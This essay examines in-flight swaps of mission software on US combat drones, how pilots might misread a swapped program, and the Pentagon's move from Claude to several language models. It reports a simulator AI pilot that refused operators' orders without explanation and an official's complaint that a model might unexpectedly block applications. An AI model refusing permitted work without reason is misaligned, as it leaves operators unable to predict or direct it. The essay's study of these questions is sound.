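On 24 February 2026, Anduril switched autonomy software in flight on its YFQ-44A, a prototype CCA. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Lattice, Anduril's own mission software, which completed the same tests before the aircraft landed.

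The sequence shows when each change happened but not who commanded it. Anduril's statement that it "was able to seamlessly switch" suggests that its staff made the second change, but the company did not say whether they made it from a control station, whether the software followed a schedule, or what anyone saw on a screen.

Of the five flights, this one came closest to a proper comparison, because both programs did the same tests in the same aircraft on the same day. The results could have shown how differently two programs carry out the same order, but neither company has published them in any detail. A list of passes would not show those differences. If the test is to stay inside a patrol area, one program might turn back five miles before the boundary and the other at the last moment. Both would pass, but a pilot used to the early turn may think that a drone running the second program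 is leaving the area.

Lattice also repeated tests that Hivemind had already finished, so it did not inherit any unfinished work. This is more like restarting a coding task with a new model than handing it over halfway. Restarting was usually the better choice for coding agents and may be for drones too, although a drone can't start over in the middle of an interception.

### Full control and single skills on Talon IQ

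Northrop Grumman's test jet, Talon IQ, can fly with or without a pilot aboard and usually runs Northrop's own mission software, Prism. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Northrop and Shield AI announced a software swap on 19 March. In flight, Prism handed full control to Shield AI's Hivemind, which flew a combat air patrol (guarding an area by flying around in it) and simulated attacks on targets. Hivemind then returned control to Prism.

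The flight of 15 April worked differently. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) reports that a test pilot took the jet to altitude and handed it to Prism. During the three-hour flight, control passed from Prism to Accelint's software, then to Applied Intuition's Acuity, and back to Prism. But Prism stayed in charge of the mission throughout and used the other companies' software only for single skills, such as a combat air patrol.

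After a full transfer, the pilot has to expect the new program's behaviour in everything the drone does. When Prism borrows a skill, the pilot has to know which company's skill is active, when it will end, and whether Prism can interrupt it. The April arrangement resembles calling a play in Playbook, except that several companies can supply the same play.

On the April flight, Accelint, Applied Intuition and Northrop each supplied a version of the combat air patrol skill. A pilot who ordered a patrol from such a drone could get any of the three, so the active version is a mode.

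Dan Salluce, a Northrop director, said Prism could select a skill to suit the mission. He also said the programs were "queued up" during the flight. Northrop has not made clear whether its staff fixed the order beforehand. If they did, the flight showed that Prism could switch between skills, but not that it could choose a good one.

| Flight | What changed | What started the change | Who was watching |
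|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-20, February 2025 | Government software to Shield AI's | Not stated | Not stated, though the government software had a monitoring display |
| MQ-20, 11 June 2025 | Government software to Hivemind | Not stated | Human commanders took part in the exercise |
| YFQ-44A, 24 February 2026 | Hivemind to Lattice | The end of Hivemind's tests, but who commanded it is not stated | Not stated |
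| Talon IQ, March 2026 | Prism to Hivemind and back, with full control | Not stated | Probably a backup pilot aboard |
| Talon IQ, 15 April 2026 | Prism to single skills from two other companies and back | Prism, possibly in an order set beforehand | A test pilot aboard |

The companies reported which manoeuvres the aircraft completed and described the swaps as rapid or seamless. They gave no figures for how long a swap took, how far the aircraft strayed from its course, or what the operators noticed.

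The pilot on Talon IQ was "mostly hands-off", according to an executive quoted by Breaking Defense. Having a pilot aboard let the companies fly new software after about a day of ground tests, instead of the longer testing that an uncrewed aircraft needs. This is a sensible way to test software, but the backup pilot's job was much easier than directing a CCA from a fighter would be. The backup pilot could feel the aircraft turn and could take the controls, while a fighter pilot would be in another aircraft, flying it and possibly miles away.

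### What officials want from swapping

Salluce told reporters that swapping offers choice, resilience, speed and capability because "different missions demand different things". Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, emphasises quick updates. A-GRA separates mission software from flight software, so developers can change the mission software often without risking the aircraft's basic safety. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Helfrich adds that the standard keeps the service from depending on one supplier. General Atomics compares the idea to an app store.

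Most of these benefits do not require changing software in flight. If a better program comes out on Tuesday, a ground crew can load it before Wednesday's mission. Suppliers can also compete just as well if crews change the software only on the ground.

Swapping programs in flight helps when the job changes after takeoff. A drone that has been escorting a fighter might get an order to search for ships, and a program that is good at searching could take over without the drone returning to base. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how much better the second program is, and none of the companies has published a comparison.

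A second program could save the aircraft if the first fails or an enemy has learned to outwit it, but none of the five flights is known to have tested this. As far as the companies have reported, the first program was working normally each time. Switching will achieve little if both programs rely on the same jammed radar. And a pilot whose drone has just begun to misbehave would have to switch in a hurry, as the pilot at Nogales did.

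The five flights show that swapping software can work, but they include too few swaps to show that it is reliable. There were at least eight, counting each borrowed skill and each return to Prism as one. Even if one swap in ten went wrong, the chance of eight smooth swaps in a row would be 43 per cent (0.9 to the eighth power). Companies also have little reason to announce a swap that goes badly.

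### The production contracts of June 2026

The Air Force has since decided to buy both aircraft that competed for the first batch of CCAs. In *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, D'Urso (2026) reports that General Atomics will build the FQ-42 and Anduril the FQ-44, the production versions of the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000.

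The U.S. Air Force is buying the mission software separately. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can compete for licences over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

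Anduril is now one of the three. As recently as February, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force was not considering Lattice for this first batch.

With one primary supplier, swaps in flight may be rare. But the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies at any time, so a pilot may find that a drone behaves differently from an identical-looking one the day before. The air traffic controllers at Prestwick, who moved between two live systems, were in a similar position. The change would happen on the ground, where there is time for a briefing, but it could still cause a mode error hours later.

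The contracts also make it important for pilots to know which program they are using. The Air Force will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, which it will judge partly from their feedback. A pilot who does not know that a drone has changed programs may blame Shield AI for something Lattice did. Hidden routing in ChatGPT creates the same problem, but with the drones the mistake could also affect which company gets paid. A log of which program was active at each moment would let the Air Force check the feedback against what happened.

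Much less is public about what the fighter pilot will see. When TWZ reported on the first swap in March 2025, it said the Air Force was still using trials to study how pilots will manage CCAs, an increasingly important question. General Atomics had earlier released a picture of a drone control system on a tablet-like device. Whatever display the Air Force chooses, the pilot will have to read it while flying a fighter, possibly in combat. A small label that works well at a desk may be as easy to miss in a cockpit as the McCain's green text.

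### What a smooth swap shows

A swap is smooth for the aircraft if the drone does not lurch, stall or lose height. It is smooth for the mission if the drone carries on with the right task under the right instructions, and for the pilot only if they know what the drone will do next. The announcements are convincing about the aircraft and partly convincing about the mission, but contain no information about the pilot.

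A very smooth swap might make the pilot's job harder. If the drone holds its course and speed while its software changes, the pilot sees nothing unusual in its flight until the new program makes a decision the old one would not have made. By then the drone may be chasing an aircraft the pilot expected it to ignore. Engineers should still remove the lurch, but they need to replace it with a signal the pilot will notice.

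Researchers could use a simulator to test whether such a signal works. Pilots would direct a drone while flying their own aircraft, and the researchers would change the drone's mission software on some runs but not others. Every few minutes, they would freeze the simulation and ask the pilots which program was active and what the drone would do if, for instance, it lost contact.

### How people worked with four AI pilots

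*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a Georgia Tech simulator study that comes closer to this question than the flights do. In the study, 27 people sat in a mock aircraft cabin and searched the sea for enemy ships while an AI pilot flew.

Twenty-two of the participants had no flight experience, so they stood in for a sensor operator rather than a fighter pilot. Each participant worked with four versions of the AI pilot, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ones.

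| AI pilot | What happened when the participant clicked on the map |
|---|---|
| Waypoint | It flew to that point |
| Collaborative | It treated the click as a request, which it could refuse without giving a reason |
| Collision avoidance | It flew to that point but steered around the ships' weapons and showed its planned path |
| Search optimisation | It flew to that point, and could also suggest a better search pattern for the participant to accept or reject |

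The same click was an order to one AI pilot and a request to another, so the four versions were modes in the sense used for autopilots. Participants were noticeably more frustrated with the collaborative pilot than with the others. In interviews afterwards, they blamed its unexplained refusals and said they wanted an AI pilot to be predictable. They liked the collision avoidance pilot and said they trusted it more.

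After each run, participants answered one question about the situation, such as how many ships of a certain type had appeared. They answered correctly 79 per cent of the time with 10 ships and 61 per cent with 20. The best AI pilot for situation awareness also depended on the number of ships. It was the collaborative pilot with 10 ships and search optimisation, which asked participants to judge its suggestions, with 20.

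Agbeyibor and colleagues take the second result as a sign that people should stay involved in decisions when the work speeds up. This is plausible, but each combination of AI pilot and workload produced only 27 right-or-wrong answers. If 70 per cent were right, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points.

The researchers also conclude that sharing authority without explanation, as the collaborative pilot did, lowers situation awareness and makes people rate their own performance lower. Their results don't fit this conclusion well, because participants rated their performance highest with the collaborative pilot and, with 10 ships, also had their best situation awareness with it. Perhaps a refusal made them look at the map again. There is much stronger evidence that refusals annoyed participants than that refusals made them less aware.

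The study did not test a swap in flight, because the AI pilot changed only between runs. The researchers varied the order of the AI pilots so that habits from one run would not distort the averages. Those habits matter in a swap, and the same data could show whether people who had just used the obedient waypoint pilot were slower to notice a refusal from the collaborative one. With 27 participants, only a large effect would be detectable.

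Researchers can also measure pilots in real aircraft. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite University of Iowa dogfight experiments that used eye tracking and heart monitoring to assess pilots' trust in an autonomous agent. Eye tracking could show whether a pilot looked at the display after a swap. Heart monitoring looks less promising, since heart rate variability had no clear relationship even to how busy people were in the Georgia Tech study.

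### What US rules require of the display

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* on 24 July. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

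The 2023 directive has three requirements for the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly indicates what they need to do and what the system will do.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for turning system functions on and off.

The directive does not specifically require a display to name the active mission software, though "transparent feedback on system status" could reasonably include the name. The first requirement is more useful to a pilot after a swap because it concerns what the system will do. If a display changed from "Hivemind" to "Lattice", the status would be correct, but the pilot would still not know how the aircraft would behave. Adding "will now return to base if contact is lost" would come closer to meeting the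 first requirement.

The directive also requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do and to make sure they understand its limits. If six suppliers' programs can fly the same aircraft, training on the aircraft alone will not be enough.

Swaps also make testing harder. Under the directive, testers must look for new "operating states" after a software change, and the Pentagon's testing director can require extra tests of each one. Changes to how a system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. Six programs allow 30 different swaps (6 × 5), counting Hivemind to Lattice separately from Lattice to Hivemind. In the language-model experiments, the order sometimes mattered. The Air Force could reduce the work by approving only a few swaps and blocking the rest.

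These rules would apply to an armed CCA, but they do not cover unarmed aircraft, so they may not have applied to every test flight. The Air Force calls its CCAs semi-autonomous, and under the directive a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. Most kinds of autonomous weapons, which can select their own targets, need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

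The difference can be in the software or in the rules for using it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could reportedly carry out an entire attack on their own but leave the final decision to an operator. If one mission program always requires the pilot's approval before firing and another fires unless the pilot objects, a pilot who didn't notice the swap could approve an attack by staying silent. That would be a far worse mode error than misjudging a turn. The safest solution is to keep the rule on firing outside the mission software, so that swapping programs can't change it.

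## The Pentagon's move to several language models

The Air Force has yet to choose a main supplier for its combat drones' software, but many people in the US military have already had to get used to new language models. On GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, users who began with Google's Gemini can now also choose ChatGPT or Grok. In Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting and analysing intelligence, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's Claude with other models. Officials say that having several models has worked well. They may be right, but they have offered mostly impressions, which are weak evidence of whether users adjusted their habits to the new models.

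### Three tools on GenAI.mil

Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with an email inviting staff to try a special version of Gemini. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that ChatGPT would join the portal, but users didn't get it until 31 August, the same day as Grok. By then, MeriTalk reports, more than 1.7 million people had signed up for GenAI.mil, out of a workforce of more than 3 million.

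That figure counts the people who have used the portal, not how often they use it, so it probably includes many who tried it once. GenAI.mil originally offered only Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so anyone who learned to use it in its first eight months learned on Gemini, whichever tool they have chosen since.

All three tools are approved at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The approval determines what data users can enter, but not which tool suits a task, and the official descriptions of ChatGPT and Grok overlap. According to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, ChatGPT Mil, the military version, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. SecureWorld (2026) lists uses for Grok for Government that range from market research for purchasing to logistics and supply chains,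 so a logistics officer could reasonably open either tool.

Users choose which product to open, but they may not choose the model or how long it reasons. At launch, ChatGPT Mil ran on GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that users would soon have GPT-5.6 Terra. An officer who returned to a half-finished project after that update might find a different model under the same product name. Grok for Government has Auto, Fast and Expert modes. In Auto, the software presumably sets how long Grok reasons before answering, much as ChatGPT's Auto mode did. If an officer reports only having "used Grok", readers can't tell which mode produced the answer.

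### Why the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a contract dispute, not because analysts had found a better model. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes, and when talks failed, it designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 August, a district judge blocked the designation and related measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October, 17 former officials urged that court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

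Claude had been hard to replace. Defense One (2026) reported in February that it was one of two large generative models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only one of the two that ranked among the most advanced. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) calls it the only model there, apparently leaving out the weaker one. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official said rivals were "just behind" for specialised government work and that this complicated an abrupt switch.

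People familiar with the dispute expected the military to need three months or more to get an equally powerful model onto those networks. Operators would have to change the data they fed into the models, rework how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements performed as expected. Most of that work concerns the software, but analysts also have to learn what to expect from the new model, even after it passes its technical tests.

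OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. MeriTalk later listed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so Maven's users can't necessarily choose from eight models.

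At least some users did not choose the change themselves. In Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Colonel Arlon Smith says the Marine Corps will not use Claude in Maven because of the department's guidance. It is unclear whether Palantir, a commander, the software or the analyst now picks the model there. If analysts pick it, they at least know when it changes.

### Conflicting dates for the change in Maven

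On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven around the end of September.

The official deadline had also moved. When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the ban on 27 February, he gave the department six months, until 27 August. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a second memo, dated 2 April, again allowed 180 days. Counted from the second memo's date, the deadline was 29 September, so Claude could have stayed in Maven until then.

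Both accounts could be partly true. Michael may have meant that the new models were running and had taken over most of the work, while some users still had access to Claude. Different parts of the military may also have switched at different times. Colonel Smith spoke on 20 March, yet Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. One of the accounts may also be wrong.

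By mid-October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar speaks as a military contractor. Michael had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, so both men had reasons to describe the change as quick and painless, but their accounts may still be true.

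The conflict over dates doesn't show that analysts were confused, because officials and journalists can disagree about when a model left a platform even if everyone using the platform can see the model's name on the screen. Sankar's statement also doesn't show that analysts knew which model they were using, since operations can continue normally while people rely on the wrong expectations. If the change came in stages, some analysts may have used Claude and its replacement in the same week, and those analysts would have had the most chances to mix up the two models.

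A record from each unit would show when it changed models. To find out whether analysts knew which model they were using, the Pentagon would have to ask them which one had written their latest summary and compare their answers with the software's log.

### Michael's argument for several models

Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the troops would have had no other to use. He added that the leading company changes every month, or perhaps every week.

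He had made a similar argument before. Fortune (2026) reports that the extent of the department's reliance on Anthropic had shocked him. MeriTalk reports that he told a defence conference the Pentagon should have "ideally all options, and then maybe you narrow them over time". An official quoted by DefenseScoop likewise defended the additions to GenAI.mil as a way to avoid dependence on one vendor.

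This is a good argument for contracts with several suppliers, as the loss of Claude shows, but it doesn't require giving every user a choice of models. The Pentagon could keep three models ready and let each team work with one at a time. That would protect it against losing a supplier and leave analysts with fewer differences between models to remember.

Michael's other argument does favour giving people a choice. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and had found Grok "way faster than both of them". He thinks the models have different strengths "depending on the mission". If he is right, somebody has to decide which model to use for each mission.

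Michael's remarks describe users' impressions and are not a published evaluation. Analysts may like a model because it writes clearly or rarely refuses, neither of which makes it accurate. He was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with the version of Claude the analysts had used, perhaps months earlier. Some of the difference could be due to ordinary progress since then, and later versions of Claude may have improved too.

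Speed is easier to judge, but a faster model may save less time than it seems to. Suppose one model summarises a report in 60 seconds and another in 10, and an analyst needs 300 seconds to check either summary. The faster model cuts the total time by about 14 per cent, from 360 seconds to 310. The analyst would save far more by skipping the check, and a model that answers almost instantly may make skipping it more tempting.

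The remarks suggest that some of Maven's users knew which model they were using, since they could compare three by name. But they may have been taking part in trials, where people would naturally pay attention to the names, while an analyst with 40 reports to read before a briefing may not.

If the leading model really changes every month, always switching to it has a drawback that Michael did not mention. An analyst who needs six weeks to learn where a model makes mistakes would never finish learning one before the next arrived, and might do better using a slightly weaker model for six months.

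### Training and users' experience

On 23 July, members of the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, according to a photo caption in Vincent's September article. Building an agent is a good way to learn about a model, because the builder sees the model's mistakes while writing the instructions. The experience doesn't necessarily prepare anyone to choose between models or retest the agent after an update. Sailors also change posts, so an agent may pass to someone who never saw the mistakes its instructions were meant to prevent.

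One official told Vincent that staff must run any work product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, partly to make them learn. The rule gives staff practice but treats AI as a single tool. Gemini and Grok might correct a draft differently, and the official who receives the result can't tell which suggested a change. Even if GenAI.mil labels every reply clearly, the label is lost when someone pastes the text into a briefing. If the briefing ended with a line naming the AI product, version and mode, the reader would know which was used.

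Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as agents and a connection to their inbox, so the difference is a poor comparison of the models themselves. The training in Hawaii suggests that some people could build agents in July, so access may have differed between groups. Michael's impressions of the models in Maven may also partly reflect how well Palantir had connected each of them.

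This official moves between two live systems, as the air traffic controllers at Prestwick did. Someone doing this might ask the office chatbot whether a colleague has replied, forgetting that it can't see their email. But neither official described being wrong about which model was active, and the complaint about GenAI.mil was about what it couldn't do.

### Prompts, checks and refusals

People keep the habits they formed with a model after they lose access to it. The hypothetical examples below show how those habits could cause trouble with a replacement.

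Many prompts contain corrections for an old model's faults. Suppose a model writes long summaries, so an analyst adds "no more than five sentences". The old model treats this as a rough target and usually writes seven. Its replacement keeps to five by leaving out a warning that the main source is unreliable, and nothing in the summary shows the analyst that anything is missing.

GenAI.mil's new tools could make such prompts last longer. ChatGPT Mil offers custom GPTs, which are chatbots with saved instructions, and Grok has reusable "playbooks" meant to preserve an organisation's knowledge. A playbook lets a new officer benefit from what a colleague worked out, but it may stay in use after the colleague has left and the version of Grok it was written for has been replaced. Each playbook should record when it was last tested and on which version. A large collection of playbooks would also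 make Grok harder to leave, creating on a small scale the dependence on one vendor that officials want to avoid.

People also fit their checking habits to a particular model. Suppose an analyst receives 200 summaries a week and checks 20, because the old model made an important error in only 1 per cent of them. The new model makes important errors in 4 per cent.

| Model | Summaries checked | Errors found, on average | Errors missed, on average |
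|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| New | 20 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| New | 80 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

If the analyst keeps checking 20, four times as many errors get through, and there is a 44 per cent chance that the first week's checks will find none. Checking 80 in the first week cuts that chance to about 4 per cent. The analyst can return to 20 if the new model is as good as the old one. The extra week of checking is worthwhile even for a more accurate model, because, like the updated AI advisers discussed earlier, it may make its errors in new places.

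Checking also works only if the analyst can find out whether an answer is right. Defense One reports that Michael has suggested using such models to predict what might happen in a conflict. An analyst may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was wrong, or may never find out. Analysts will therefore learn from experience to correct their habits much more slowly with predictions than with summaries, which they can compare with the original report.

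Users can be caught out when a model refuses a request they expected it to answer. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that Claude might "unexpectedly block certain applications". An analyst who is used to refusals may also start to treat an answer as a sign that the request was allowed. Suppose the old model refused to compile a file on a named American, and the new one does it at once. The law hasn't changed, but the analyst no longer gets a warning they relied on.

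The opposite mistake is to assume that a new model has the old one's limits. An analyst who remembers that the old model wouldn't discuss a certain weapon may never ask its replacement about it, and so may keep doing work by hand that the new model could do. Nothing on the screen would correct this belief, because the analyst never tests it.

Users can't tell from reports about contracts what a new model will refuse. In February, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. In August, an OpenAI executive said that the version on GenAI.mil came with "clear safeguards". Both statements can be true if the companies removed some restrictions and kept others. Contract terms also apply to what the Pentagon does with a model's answers, so a model may answer a request that the contract forbids.

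A unit could keep a dozen requests from its own work, including two or three that a model should refuse, and have each analyst try them whenever the model changes. If the new model answers one it should have refused, the analyst learns before a real case comes up not to rely on the model to refuse.
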